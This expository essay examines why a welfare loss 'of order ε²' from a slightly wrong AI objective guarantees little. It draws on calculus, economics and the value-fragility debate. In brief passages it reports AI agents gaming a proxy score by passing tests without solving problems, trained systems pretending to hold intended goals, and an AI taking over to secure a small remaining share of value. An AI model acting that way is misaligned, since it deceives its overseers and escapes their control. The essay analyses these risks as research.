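# Second-order welfare loss and finite errors in an AI's objective: why "order ε²" is not a guarantee

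## What does it mean to say that a loss is of order ε²?

An optimiser is a person or machine that ranks the available options by some objective and takes the one at the top. That objective is often a stand-in for the one people care about. A government may guide policy by an index of welfare, and developers train AI systems on a score that approximates what they want. Small errors in the stand-in usually make the chosen option slightly worse than the best one, and the difference in value is the loss. By elementary calculus, the loss near a smooth peak shrinks with the square of the error, so an error one tenth as large causes about one hundredth of the loss. Mathematicians say that such a loss is "of order ε²" and write O(ε²), where ε (epsilon) is the size of the error.

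The calculus is correct, but whether it implies that a slightly wrong objective does little damage depends on what "of order ε²" means, and the phrase means less than it appears to.

### A planner with a slightly wrong objective

Take a planner who divides a fixed budget between health and schools. Let x be the share that goes to health, which leaves 1 − x for schools. The true objective, U, measures how good each division is by the standard we care about. Suppose that the two services matter equally and that each brings diminishing returns, in this form:

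U(x) = ½ ln x + ½ ln(1 − x)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The best division is an even one, x* = ½. This is an interior optimum, meaning it lies away from the ends of the range, so the slope of U must be zero there. Otherwise the planner could gain by shifting a little money one way or the other.

The planner does not have U, so she maximises a proxy objective V = U + εh, where the objective error εh has size ε and shape h. Let h(x) = x, so that the proxy overvalues health spending. The share x_ε that maximises V is then slightly above one half. The welfare loss, U(x*) − U(x_ε), is the true value she gives up by choosing x_ε.

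The size of that loss follows from a short argument that works for any smooth U and h of one variable. Write μ for the curvature of U at its peak, so that U''(x*) = −μ with μ positive, and write d = x_ε − x* for the distance the choice moves. At x* the slope of the true objective is zero. At x_ε the slope of the proxy is zero, which gives

U'(x_ε) + εh'(x_ε) = 0.

The slope of U falls at the rate μ near the peak, so at a short distance d it has gone from 0 to about −μd. Over the same distance the slope of h hardly changes, and h'(x*) can stand in for h'(x_ε). The equation becomes −μd + εh'(x*) ≈ 0, and therefore

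d ≈ εh'(x*)/μ.

The choice moves in proportion to the error. To price the move, expand U around its peak:

U(x_ε) ≈ U(x*) + U'(x*)d − ½μd².

The middle term would make the loss proportional to ε. It drops out because U'(x*) = 0, and what remains is

loss ≈ ½μd² ≈ ε²h'(x*)²/(2μ).

The loss is of order ε² only because the first-order term vanishes. If the best option is at a boundary, the slope of U there need not be zero, so the first-order term can remain. If the planner chooses many quantities, a matrix replaces μ, but the loss is still of order ε².

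In the budget example μ = 4 and h' = 1, so the health share moves by about ε/4 and the loss is about ε²/8. The example also has an exact answer, with which to check the estimate:

loss = ½ ln((1 + √(1 + ε²))/2)

At ε = 0.1 the planner gives health 52.5% of the budget, where 50% would be best. The exact loss is 0.001245 and the estimate is 0.00125. With this U, a loss of that size does the same harm as cutting the whole budget by about an eighth of one percent, which is small given that 2.5% of the budget is misplaced. At ε = 1 the exact loss is 0.094 and the estimate is 0.125, a third too high. This error can't be seen in the derivation, because each step marked ≈ drops a remainder without calculating its size.

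### Two numbers that nobody has to state

The O symbol, which Paul Bachmann introduced in 1894 and Edmund Landau later popularised, puts such estimates on a rigorous footing. For a quantity that shrinks towards zero, the definition in John D. Cook's *Big-O and related notation* comes to this: the loss is O(ε²) as ε → 0 if

there is a constant C > 0, and there is a threshold δ > 0, such that loss(ε) ≤ Cε² whenever |ε| < δ.

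C is called the implied constant, and the errors smaller than δ make up the bound's region of validity. The definition says only that "there is" such a C and such a δ. Logicians call this phrase an existential quantifier and write it ∃. It is easy to overlook in ordinary mathematical prose, but *Verifying Asymptotic Time Complexity of Imperative Programs in Isabelle* (2018), which concerns proofs that a computer checks line by line, uses a definition that opens with ∃c and ∃N. There, N is a threshold for large inputs, whereas δ in the planner's problem is a threshold for small errors. A person can prove that a loss is O(ε²) without knowing C or δ, because the proof only has to show that suitable values exist.

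De Bruijn (1957), in *Cursus asymptotiek*, described the symbol as a way of suppressing information. It replaces a number that has certain properties with the knowledge that some such number exists. He thought this worthwhile because the weaker knowledge is much easier to handle in a long calculation. Mathematicians also usually leave implied constants unspecified because they are "quite tedious to compute", as Tao (2026) remarks in *The integrated explicit analytic number theory network*. His slides describe a project to combine many papers on explicit number theory, where mathematicians do compute the constants, into one computer-checked "spreadsheet".

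Three losses, all O(ε²), show what the notation can hide. The first is 0.5ε², the second is 5000ε², and the third is 0.5ε² when ε is below 0.001 and 1 otherwise.

| Loss | Numbers that satisfy the definition | Loss at ε = 0.0005 | Loss at ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5ε² | C = 0.5, any δ | 0.000000125 | 0.00125 |
| 5000ε² | C = 5000, any δ | 0.00125 | 12.5 |
| 0.5ε², then 1 from ε = 0.001 | C = 0.5, δ = 0.001 | 0.000000125 | 1 |

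The same small error, 0.05, produces very different losses in the three cases. In the planner's units, a loss of 0.00125 is again like losing an eighth of one percent of the budget, a loss of 1 is like losing 63% of it, and a loss of 12.5 is like losing all but about four parts in a million. Someone who knows only that the loss is O(ε²) cannot tell which of these to expect.

A simple situation can produce the third loss. Suppose that far from x* there is another option, truly worth 1 less than the best one, and that the proxy overrates it by about 1000ε. While ε is below 0.001, the overrating is too small to make up for the difference in true value, so the optimiser stays near x* and loses almost nothing. Above 0.001, the bad option has the highest proxy score and the optimiser jumps to it, and the derivatives at x* can't predict this because none of them depends on that option.

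The two hidden numbers also trade off against each other. If C is 1,000,000, the third loss satisfies the inequality for every ε, with no threshold. But the bound at ε = 0.05 is then 2,500, which is too large to be useful. Some algorithms, including some for multiplying matrices, have the same problem, because they are asymptotically faster than the usual ones but slower at every practical size.

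If the errors that occur in practice never fall below a certain size, an O(ε²) claim puts no limit on the loss from any of them, since the claim applies only to errors smaller than δ, and δ may lie below that size. *Asymptotic classes via definable quotients* (2026), a paper in mathematical logic, describes a similar problem with little-o, a related symbol for quantities that become negligible beside others as some size grows. When the sizes under study have an upper limit, the threshold above which a little-o claim applies can be set higher than that limit, so every such claim is "formally vacuous".

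### A limit, an approximation and a guaranteed bound

People use "the loss is second-order" for statements of quite different strength. The derivation shows that loss/ε² tends to h'(x*)²/(2μ) as ε goes to zero, provided that the remainders are handled carefully and x_ε approaches x* as the error shrinks. This is a limit, so it describes how the ratio behaves as ε approaches zero, not its value at any particular ε. De Bruijn wrote that a limit formula is a statement about infinitely many values of n that "does not state anything about any special value of n".

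An approximation describes the loss at a particular value of ε, as in "at ε = 0.1 the loss is about 0.00125." That approximation is good in the planner's case, but the word "about" gives no bound on the error.

A guaranteed bound is an inequality with every constant stated that holds for every error in a stated range. The planner's problem happens to have one. Since √(1 + ε²) is never more than 1 + ε²/2, and ln(1 + t) is never more than t, the exact formula gives

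loss ≤ ε²/8 for every ε.

This bound looks almost the same as the estimate from the derivation, but it needed a further proof that used the shape of U over its whole range. The derivation needed only the slope and curvature at the peak. Similar bounds exist for other objectives, but they require assumptions about how U and h behave away from x*.

In de Bruijn's example, an explicit bound such as |f(n) − 1| < 3/n implies that |f(n) − 1| < A/n for some constant A, which implies that f(n) tends to 1. Similarly, if the planner's loss is at most Cε² for a known C, then the loss is O(ε²), which implies that it vanishes as ε does. Neither implication holds in reverse. A loss equal to |ε| also vanishes as ε does but is not O(ε²), and knowing that a loss is O(ε²) does not give the value of C.

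The notes also contain a comic dialogue about the practical consequences of this. The lectures grew into a textbook, *Asymptotic Methods in Analysis* (1958), and Temme (2013) singles out the dialogue in *Asymptotiek*, an appreciation written after de Bruijn's death. In the dialogue, a numerical analyst wants the value of a function f(x) to within 1%. A colleague who specialises in asymptotics offers f(x) = 1/x + O(1/x²) and can guarantee an error below 8/x² for x above 10,000, but the analyst's x is 100. Extending the guarantee to x = 100 raises the constant from 8 to 57,000, which allows an error of 5.7 in a quantity that the analyst already knows to lie between 0 and 1. More work brings the constant down to 20, for an error of at most 20%. A computer then finds that f(100) is 0.01137, about 14% above 1/x.

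The true multiplier at x = 100 was therefore about 14, and the first valid bound had overstated it by a factor of about four thousand. A weak bound is poor evidence that a loss is large, just as O(ε²) is poor evidence that it is small. The colleague's formula was unsuitable at x = 100, but it is entirely satisfactory a few days later, when the analyst needs f(1000), which would take the computer a month to calculate.

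Part of the confusion may come from the word "order" itself. According to its summary, the textbook chapter *Asymptotics* explains order notation "both in a formal mathematical and a practical numerical sense". In the practical sense, a quantity of order ε² is roughly as big as ε², or about 0.0025 when ε = 0.05. The formal sense allows ε² to be multiplied by any fixed constant, so the same quantity could be 12.5 if the constant were 5,000. A reader who takes a formal statement in the practical sense assumes, without noticing, that the constant is near 1.

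### One problem or a whole family

Arguments about AI seldom concern a single pair of functions U and h. The usual claim is that a slightly wrong objective does little harm, whatever the task. Because this claim covers a family of problems, the order of the quantifiers matters. "For each problem there are a C and a δ" is much weaker than "there are a C and a δ that work for every problem", which mathematicians call the uniform version.

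Consider problems k = 1, 2, 3, ..., with U(x) = −x²/(2k) and h(x) = x. The peak of U gets flatter as k grows. In problem k, the proxy moves the choice from 0 to kε, and the loss is exactly kε²/2. Each loss is O(ε²) for fixed k, but no single C makes Cε² an upper bound for every k. At ε = 0.01, the loss is 0.5 in problem 10,000 and 50 in problem 1,000,000.

Uniformity can also fail when only the threshold depends on the parameter, which is why de Bruijn requires both the constant and the threshold to be independent of it. His example is k²/(1 + kx²) for large x. For each fixed k it is O(1/x), and the constant 1 works for every k, but only once x is greater than k. If k = x², the function becomes x⁴/(1 + x⁴), which approaches 1. The same problem arises for the planner with a family of losses like the third one in the table, where the jump is at ε = 1/k. C = 0.5 works for all of them below the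 jump, but for any given error, however small, most of the family has already jumped.

Written mathematics does not always show whether a claim is uniform. *O-notation in algorithm analysis* (2013) reports that some textbooks define O for functions of one variable and then "silently continue using the notation over multiple variables too", without defining it. *Verifying Asymptotic Time Complexity of Imperative Programs in Isabelle* warns that such informal reasoning is especially prone to error when there are several variables. A common remedy is to add a subscript to the O for each parameter the constant depends on. *Local Bernstein theory, and lower bounds for Lebesgue constants* (2026) does this, but states that it will often omit the most frequent parameters to reduce clutter. Specialists can infer the missing subscripts from context. A bare O(ε²) about an AI system's objective may have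 no such context, and its constant could depend on the number of things people want the system to care about.

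## Where does the second-order argument come from, and who uses it about AI?

The second-order argument is most familiar from economics, where it usually explains why people tolerate small mistakes. It rests on the envelope theorem, which describes how the best attainable payoff changes when circumstances change slightly.

Let f(x, a) be the payoff from choosing x when some circumstance, such as a price or a tax rate, has the value a. Let x*(a) be the best choice in that circumstance and v(a) the payoff it brings. When a changes, v changes for two reasons. The circumstance affects the payoff directly, and the person also adjusts x. By the chain rule,

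v'(a) = ∂f/∂a + (∂f/∂x) · (dx*/da).

At an interior optimum ∂f/∂x is zero, so the second term drops out and v'(a) = ∂f/∂a, which is the envelope theorem. Adjusting x adds nothing to first order, so someone who leaves x unchanged after a small change in a loses only a second-order amount.

The theorem also gives the result about proxy objectives. Let the circumstance be the error itself, so that the payoff is U + εh and v(ε) is the highest attainable proxy score. Then v'(ε) = h(x_ε), and the true value of the system's choice is

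U(x_ε) = v(ε) − εv'(ε).

The derivative of the right-hand side is −εv''(ε), which is zero at ε = 0. The true value therefore starts out flat as the error grows, although the proxy score may not. In the planner's budget problem, an error of 0.1 raises the top proxy score by about 0.051 while the true value falls by about 0.001.

### Firms that leave their prices alone

Akerlof and Yellen (1985), in *A near rational model of the business cycle*, applied this reasoning to an old puzzle in macroeconomics. If firms can change their prices and wages whenever they like, it is hard to see why a change in the money supply should affect how much they produce. In Akerlof and Yellen's model, some firms leave their prices and wages unchanged after a monetary shock. The loss to each of these firms is second order in the size of the shock, but the effect on output and employment is first order.

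Suppose a firm has constant unit costs and loses about 3% of its sales for each 1% it adds to its price. If its price is 1% below the most profitable one, it gives up about 0.03% of its profit. If the money supply then grows by 1%, spending grows with it, and no firm changes its prices, customers buy 1% more goods. Few managers would act over a 0.03% loss of profit, but a 1% change in national output is serious.

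To get this result, Akerlof and Yellen needed each firm's profit to be a smooth function of its own price and wage. They therefore assumed that each firm sells a somewhat distinctive product and that higher wages make its staff work harder. Under perfect competition, a firm that charges slightly more than its rivals loses all its customers, so its profit has no smooth peak.

The difference between the two effects comes from a condition that is easy to forget: a loss is second order only when the measure of the loss is the function that someone was maximising. Suppose that x_p maximises a firm's profit π, and let W be the welfare of society. If the firm misses x_p by a small distance d, then

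change in π ≈ ½π''(x_p)d²,

change in W ≈ W'(x_p)d.

The slope of π is zero at x_p by construction, but the slope of W need not be zero there.

Suppose the planner works for a ministry whose own objective is best served by giving health 60% of the budget, and she gives it 61% by mistake. The loss is tiny by the ministry's objective. But the true objective U peaks at 50%, and the mistake lowers it by 0.0044, about 22 times as much as a slip from 50% to 51% would. A slip to 59% would have raised U by 0.0039. First-order effects can therefore be gains as well as losses, but the calculus no longer supports the claim that small errors hardly matter.

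### When errors spread through a market

Hassan and Mertens (2011) describe a similar gap in a model of the stock market in *The Social Cost of Near-Rational Investment*. Each household sees the price of stocks and has some private information about future productivity. Households are sometimes slightly too optimistic and sometimes slightly too pessimistic, and their errors are correlated. They could avoid the errors by thinking harder, but they don't because the errors are "almost costless from the perspective of an individual household", a result Hassan and Mertens derive directly from the envelope theorem.

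The households' errors average out to zero, but their effects on society don't cancel out, because people also learn from prices. When households are a little too optimistic, they push the price up. Others take the higher price as a sign of good news, become more optimistic and push it up further. In the estimated model, this amplified noise removes about half of the information in households' private signals from asset prices. An individual household would gain only 0.13% of lifetime consumption by avoiding its errors, whereas society loses 5.31% of permanent consumption, about forty times as much.

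Most of the 5.31% depends on how much people dislike waiting for uncertainty to resolve, which is hard to measure. But 1.5 percentage points come from greater risk to individual consumption and leisure, which alone is more than ten times the private cost. The model also treats the information households receive as fixed, but noisier prices might prompt them to gather more, which could reduce the damage. Hassan and Mertens published the journal version in the *American Economic Review* in 2017.

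*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) applies the distinction between private and social loss to AI. In its model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents that value both the firm's profit and a proxy score. An agent may divert capacity from useful work to raise that score, for example by passing a test without solving the underlying problem. The more capacity the agents divert in total, the more likely a loss to every firm becomes.

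An owner deciding how much capacity to install treats this common risk as given, because one firm's effect on it is negligible. In equilibrium, the last unit of capacity is worth just what it costs the owner, so investing slightly less would cost the owner almost nothing, but the effect on everyone else is first order. Under the conditions Pinter sets out for an economy with one sector, a small coordinated cut in AI capacity raises human welfare. With two sectors the effect can reverse, and he gives an example in which more capacity in one sector lowers total diversion. The paper is better evidence for how the problem works than for how large it is, because Pinter got his parameter values by asking AI models for plausible ones. Those values imply little diversion for now.

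The same logic applies to a developer deciding how much to spend on correcting an AI system's objective. If the developer weighs only its own profit, spending slightly less than the most profitable amount causes a second-order loss of profit, but the size of that loss does not limit the harm to others.

### Is value fragile?

In writing on AI risk, the best-known claim about faulty objectives seems to contradict the second-order argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky was one of the first people to work on the safety of advanced AI. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, held that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by "a goal system with detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". (Metamorals are, roughly, the standards by which people revise their morals.)

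In each of his examples, a mind has nearly all of human value but lacks one part. One mind lacks boredom, so it replays "a single highly optimized experience" until the end of time. Another wants the feeling of discovery or friendship but does not care whether anything real lies behind the feeling. A third makes real discoveries but puts no value on conscious experience, so there may be nobody to enjoy them. Yudkowsky wrote, "Not every single blow will shatter all value", but he thought that more than one such omission would.

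Yudkowsky's examples are of omitted attributes, which matter in U but have no weight in V. If ε measures the fraction of an attribute's proper weight that is missing, an omission is the case ε = 1. The second-order argument concerns what happens as ε approaches zero, so these examples do not refute it, and it gives no reason to think omissions are harmless. Yudkowsky also worried about values "disturbed in the wrong dimension", but the essay gives no example of a disturbance milder than omission.

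Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts made this objection in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She wrote that Yudkowsky's examples show that value is "not resilient to having components of it moved to zero", which "doesn't seem to imply much about smaller perturbations". Someone could call human faces fragile on the same grounds, she wrote, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a face. A child drawing from memory may forget the nose, but a machine-learning system trained on photographs rarely does. She suspected that forgetting boredom is likewise a mistake people make when writing down human values by hand, and that a system that learns from data would make smaller mistakes.

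Grace also pointed out that people's values differ, even after long reflection. An AI system whose values fall within the human range would therefore be no worse, in expectation, than a future run by some other person. The important question is then how close is close enough, and she said that nobody knows. She said an AI system's values could differ from their target because the training examples are finite, so the fit will be imperfect, or because training might produce a system that only pretends to have the intended goals. In the second case, the real goals "could be just about anything".

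Grace's claim that training on more data should reduce the average error is plausible. Her example of generated faces is less convincing, because a program that generates typical faces does not search for the image that scores highest as a face. An optimiser does search for the highest score, so it may end up where the learned standard is least like the real one. As "minor additional evidence", Grace said that she did not know how to describe a slight difference in utility functions that would be catastrophic. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a theoretical example in which a small reward for a means to the real goal is enough to cause severe misalignment.

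### Sensitive to what?

Some of this dispute arises because the word "fragile" is incomplete on its own. It is best read as a measure of how much the value of the final outcome changes when something about the starting point changes by a given amount. To apply it, one has to specify what changes, how to measure the change, and what kind of system then acts on the result. Changing a system's training is different from changing the finished objective of a perfect maximiser, and a cautious system may do less harm than a maximiser with the same faulty objective.

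Whether a sharper peak (a larger μ) makes the outcome more or less fragile depends on what is held fixed. If something moves the choice by a fixed distance d, the loss is about ½μd², which grows with μ. If the objective has a fixed error instead, the loss is about ε²h'(x*)²/(2μ), which shrinks as μ grows because the same error moves the choice a shorter distance.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) uses an expansion of the first kind to warn rather than reassure. It concerns fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, which shifts the model's parameters. Its theorem shows that, near the aligned model, the harm to a given skill is at least a quadratic term minus a remainder of cubic order. The quadratic term counts only the part of the shift that lies in a few sensitive directions. This bound also has a hidden constant, and if the cubic remainder is large at realistic shifts,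 the guaranteed harm may be zero.

In *Value fragility and AI takeover*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) defines value fragility as the claim that slightly different value systems, "when subject to extreme optimization", tend to lead in "importantly-different directions". He does not treat the claim as established. He thinks neither the familiar examples nor the abstract arguments yet show when to expect fragility, and that constantly using AI systems that want paperclips as the example biases the discussion, because paperclips are much more than slightly different from human values. It is less clear what would happen with a system that tried to be helpful, harmless and honest but had slightly odd concepts of all three.

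This claim differs from the one about ε² because it concerns "extreme optimization". The quadratic formula describes what happens as the error shrinks while the available options stay fixed. In Carlsmith's definition, the error stays fixed while the optimiser becomes more powerful and can reach options further from anything people had in mind. Both claims could be true. A small enough error might be harmless for any given set of options, but whatever the size of the error, a powerful enough optimiser might find an option where that error is ruinous.

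Carlsmith also observes that a small difference in value can lead to drastic behaviour when acting on it takes little effort. Suppose an AI system would get 99% of everything it wants in a world under human control. If it could take over very easily, and without breaking any rule it respects, the last 1% might still be reason enough to do so.

The closest thing to the second-order argument in this debate is an undated research note from the group Dovetail, *Formalizing the fragility of values*. It begins with a case of extreme fragility. Putting a minus sign in front of a description of human values is "essentially a one-bit change", yet it produces the worst possible optimised outcome. But the note goes on to say that small changes usually have small effects. If something like a convex loss function represents the values, a small ("epsilon") change in the parameters produces only a small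 ("delta") change in where the optimum lies and how good it is. (A convex function is shaped like a bowl, so its lowest point corresponds to the peak of U.)

That is a claim about continuity. The effect shrinks as the change does, but the note gives no rate. The group did not conclude that slightly wrong values are safe. It expected "a non-trivial fraction" of the approximations that might end up in a real AI system to be catastrophic under plausible optimisation, and another such fraction to turn out well. The minus sign also shows why the choice of measure matters so much. The two descriptions differ by a single symbol but give vastly different values to almost every outcome, whereas a proxy that is close to U at every available outcome can do only limited harm.

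### The argument in full

None of these writers argues that a slightly wrong AI objective must do little harm because the loss is of order ε². Grace comes closest to that conclusion, but she argues from the behaviour of trained systems and never mentions the square of the error. Dovetail's mathematics is the most similar, but its conclusion is mixed. Contributors to online discussions have expanded U to second order around its best outcome, though mainly to ask which directions of change are dangerous. Explicit published versions of the argument are rare, if any exist, and it seems to be mostly an intuition among people who know some calculus.

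The intuition still deserves a fair hearing, and for that it needs its missing premises. In its strongest form, the argument runs:

1. A single true objective U ranks the outcomes, and U is also the measure of the loss.
2. The best available option, x*, is an interior optimum, where U is smooth and curves downward in every direction.
3. The AI system maximises V = U + εh, where h is smooth, and its choice x_ε approaches x* as ε shrinks.
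4. For the task in question, people know a moderate number C and a threshold δ such that the loss is at most Cε² whenever |ε| is below δ.
5. The same C and δ still work when people care about more things and when the system has more options.
6. Training brings |ε| below δ, and makes it small enough for Cε² to be negligible beside what is at stake.

It follows that the welfare loss is negligible.

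The conclusion follows from the premises. By calculus, the first three imply that some C and some δ exist, and people who say "the loss is only second order" usually stop there.

These disagreements concern different premises. Akerlof and Yellen's example of firms bears on premise 1, because a system tuned to its developer's objective may leave the developer almost unharmed and everyone else much worse off. Premise 5 may fail under the extreme optimisation Carlsmith describes. The omissions Yudkowsky describes are errors too large for premise 6, while Grace's examples of trained systems are a reason to think such large errors will be uncommon. But even if she is right that more data makes the error smaller, how small it has to be depends on C and δ, and we can't work out either value from a convincing picture of a face.

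## What is hidden in the constant in front of ε²?

For the planner, who chooses one number, the multiplier of ε² is h'(x*)²/(2μ). It is large if the error slopes steeply at the best choice, or if the true objective curves only slightly there. An AI system usually sets many quantities at once, so an error in its objective has a direction as well as a size, and two errors of the same size can cause very different losses.

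### From one quantity to many

Now let x be a list of n numbers, such as the budgets of n public services. The slope of U becomes the gradient, ∇U, a list with one slope for each number in x. Curvature becomes an n-by-n table called the Hessian matrix, ∇²U, because each slope can change with every number in x. The diagonal entries are ordinary second derivatives, and the rest describe interactions, such as whether an extra nurse does more good in a hospital with more doctors.

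Since U curves downward in every direction at its peak, it is convenient to flip the sign and write A = −∇²U(x*). A small move d away from x* then costs about ½dᵀAd, which is the many-variable version of ½μd². (The T turns the column of numbers d into a row, so that the product is a single number.)

The steps of the earlier derivation carry over. At x_ε the gradient of the proxy is zero:

∇U(x_ε) + ε∇h(x_ε) = 0.

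Close to the peak, ∇U(x_ε) is about −Ad, and ∇h(x*) can stand in for ∇h(x_ε). Therefore Ad ≈ ε∇h(x*), and

d ≈ εA⁻¹∇h(x*).

Multiplying by A converts a move into the slope that the optimiser meets after making it. The inverse matrix, A⁻¹, converts a slope back into a move. Putting this d into ½dᵀAd gives

loss ≈ ½ε² ∇hᵀ(−∇²U)⁻¹∇h,

where every derivative is the one at x*.

The formula is easier to read after a turn of the axes. At any peak of this kind there are n perpendicular directions along which the interactions disappear. If μᵢ is the curvature of U along one of these directions and gᵢ is the slope of h along it, then

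loss ≈ ½ε²(g₁²/μ₁ + g₂²/μ₂ + ... + gₙ²/μₙ).

The constant is large when h is steep, and also when h slopes along a direction in which U is nearly flat, because that direction's small μᵢ is in the denominator. Every direction adds a term, so the constant can grow with the number of things that matter. The height of h does not affect the constant. A proxy that gives every option a thousand extra points has a huge error but causes no loss, because the same option still ranks first.

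### The same error in two directions

Take the true objective

U = −½(x² + 0.01y²).

The best choice is x = 0, y = 0, where the curvature is 1 along x and 0.01 along y. For example, x could be the millions that a planner moves from schools to health, and y the millions she moves between two hospitals in the same town. A mistake in y matters less because the two hospitals do much the same work.

Suppose the proxy gives slightly too much weight to health, with h = x and ε = 0.1. It peaks where −x + 0.1 = 0, so she moves 0.1 million too much, and the loss is ½ × 0.1² = 0.005. If the proxy instead gives too much weight to one of the hospitals, with h = y and the same ε, the condition becomes −0.01y + 0.1 = 0. She then moves 10 million, and the loss is ½ × 0.01 × 10² = 0.5.

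The two errors are equally large and equally steep, but the one along y causes a hundred times as much loss. It moves the choice a hundred times as far, which alone would multiply the loss by 10,000, but the curvature along y is a hundred times lower, which divides the loss by 100. These figures are exact because U is quadratic and h is linear. The smallest C that satisfies the definition is 0.5 for the error along x and 50 for the error along y.

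The error also doesn't have to point straight along the flat direction to increase the loss. If a tilt of the same steepness points 10 degrees away from the x axis, the loss is about 0.020, four times the loss from a tilt exactly along x. Three quarters of that 0.020 comes from the small component along y. Averaged over all directions, the loss is about 0.25, half of the worst case.

### Why flat directions are easy to overlook

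A planner might test which parts of the budget need attention by deliberately making small mistakes. Moving one million in the x direction lowers welfare by 0.5, while moving the same amount in the y direction lowers it by only 0.005. She would reasonably conclude that the split between the hospitals hardly matters, and spend her time on getting health and schools right.

Her test measures the loss from a move of fixed length, but an optimiser with a faulty objective keeps shifting money as long as the proxy score rises. It stops only when the true objective falls as fast as the proxy's error rises, and in a flat direction that happens only after a large move. Checking the proxy's scores near the best choice wouldn't reveal this to her either, because in both cases they are wrong by 0.1 for every million moved.

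The result even looks like an improvement. At y = 10 the proxy score is 0.5 higher than at the best choice, x*, while the true value is 0.5 lower. In general, the apparent gain from leaving x* equals the true loss to second order, because the error raises the score by about twice the loss and the loss itself cancels half of that increase.

Investors have lived with this problem for decades. In mean-variance optimisation, which Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952, an investor chooses holdings to maximise expected return minus λ times the variance of the return, where λ expresses her dislike of risk. Suppose she can borrow freely and can hold negative amounts of a stock by selling borrowed shares. Lee, Bae and Jeon (2024), in *Return Prediction for Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection*, give a formula for what her portfolio is truly worth when she chooses it with the wrong forecasts. If the forecasts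 are wrong by a list of amounts e, subtracting that worth from the worth of the best portfolio gives

loss = eᵀΣ⁻¹e/(4λ).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each return varies and how closely the returns move together. This is the general formula with ε∇h = e and A = 2λΣ, and it is again exact.

Suppose two stocks each have a volatility of 20% a year, their correlation is 0.95, and λ is 2. If both forecasts are one percentage point too high, the investor puts an extra 3% of her wealth into each stock, and the mistake costs her the equivalent of 0.03 percentage points of return a year. If one forecast is a point too high and the other a point too low, she buys extra shares of the first stock worth 125% of her wealth and sells the same amount of the second. That costs her the equivalent of 1.25 points a year, 39 times as much. Swapping one stock for a near-copy barely changes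 her risk, so only a very large swap adds enough risk to outweigh the gain she mistakenly expects.

Fonseca (2026), in *The Decision Geometry of Covariance Estimation for the Global Minimum-Variance Portfolio*, recalls that Richard Michaud called the method an "error-maximiser" in 1989, and that many sophisticated versions of it later failed to beat an equal split between the assets. Fonseca studies the portfolio with the lowest variance, which requires an estimate of Σ but no forecasts of return. He proves that the extra variance is exactly quadratic in the distance between the chosen portfolio and the best one. He also shows that some errors in the estimate are harmless. For example, if every entry of Σ is estimated to be three times too large, the investor still chooses the right portfolio.

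A flat direction is dangerous only if the optimiser has room to move along it. Best and Grauer (1991) found that when an investor's only constraint was her budget, an efficient portfolio's holdings, mean return and variance could all be extremely sensitive to a change in one asset's expected return. When she also could not hold negative amounts of any asset, a "surprisingly small" increase for one asset still drove half of the securities out of the portfolio, but the portfolio's returns were not sensitive, probably because this constraint limits how far the holdings can drift. Likewise, if the planner's ministry let her move no more than one million between the hospitals, the welfare loss from the tilt along y would be 0.005 instead of 0.5.

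Average accuracy is a poor guide to the loss because the direction of an error matters so much. Lee and colleagues trained some forecasting models only for accuracy and others partly or wholly on how good the resulting portfolios were. The second group made larger forecasting errors but earned a higher return in 27 of the 32 reported comparisons. The exact formula does not apply to these tests because they did not allow negative holdings, but the results support the same conclusion.

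### Small in what units?

Suppose that a loss is 0.5ε² when ε is expressed as a fraction. An error of 0.05 then gives a loss of 0.00125. If ε is expressed in percentage points instead, the same error is 5 and the same loss is 0.00005ε². The constant is 10,000 times smaller only because the units changed.

The choice of units also affects whether squaring an error seems to shrink it or enlarge it, since 0.05 squared is 0.0025 and 5 squared is 25. Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018), in *POTs*, studied companies whose model of the public good is slightly wrong, and derived an expression with the same structure as the many-variable formula, a gradient on each side of an inverse Hessian. They took it as a warning and wrote that the harm grows "quadratically fast" as the company's model departs from the truth. Other people find the same exponent comforting when they read "order ε²". Neither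 reaction has much basis without the constant and its units.

Even the claim that the proxy V is close to the true objective U depends on a choice of scale. Multiplying V by ten does not change which option ranks first. So if V = 10U, the gap between the two functions is 9U, which may be enormous, but the loss is zero. Anyone measuring the error must first decide how many points of proxy score count as one unit of true value.

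The units of x matter in a different way. In the hospital example, suppose the planner counts transfers between hospitals in tens of millions, and write Y = y/10. The true objective becomes −½(x² + Y²), which is equally curved in both directions, so the flat direction is gone. But the error h = y becomes 10Y, which is ten times as steep, and the loss is still 0.5. Whether the loss is attributed to a flat objective or a steep error therefore depends partly on the choice of units, and only the combination g²/μ stays the same when those units change.

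A loss can only be called small relative to something else measured in the same units as U. The obvious choice is the amount at stake, such as the gap in true value between the best option and doing nothing. A loss of 0.5 is trivial if that gap is 1,000, but if the gap is 0.6, the optimiser has lost most of what it could have achieved. Economists often avoid the problem by working with percentage changes throughout, and some second-order terms are large by that measure.

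### Oil in the 1970s

In 1978 Charles Hulten proved that if markets are efficient and an industry becomes 1% less productive, total output falls, to first order, by 1% times the ratio of that industry's total sales to GDP. This is the envelope theorem applied to an economy that already uses its resources optimally.

Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, studied what the theorem leaves out. Electricity producers and Walmart each have sales of about 4% of American GDP, so the theorem gives the same estimate for a large failure of either. This is implausible because shoppers can go to another shop, but most businesses can't run without electricity. Economists call inputs complements when a shortage of one makes the others much less useful, and complementarity enters only in the second-order term.

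To see how large that term can be, Baqaee and Farhi looked at the oil crises, when they estimate that world crude oil production fell 13% below trend. In 1972 the world spent 1.8% of its GDP on crude oil, so the first-order estimate of the loss is 1.8% × 13%, or 0.23% of world output. But buyers could not easily do without oil. Its price rose from $3.50 a barrel in 1972 to a peak of $37 in 1980, and spending on it was 7.6% of world GDP by 1979. Each lost barrel therefore did more harm than the one before. The second-order estimate uses the average of the two spending shares, 4.7%, and comes to 0.61% of world output.

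The second-order term is therefore about 0.38% of output, roughly 60% larger than the first-order term it is meant to correct. Baqaee and Farhi concede that one can "easily quibble" with the 13% figure. The ratio of 2.6 between the two estimates does not depend on that figure, but it does depend on treating the rise in oil's share as an effect of the shortage. An earlier draft, Baqaee and Farhi (2017), put the estimates at 0.7% and 2.4%.

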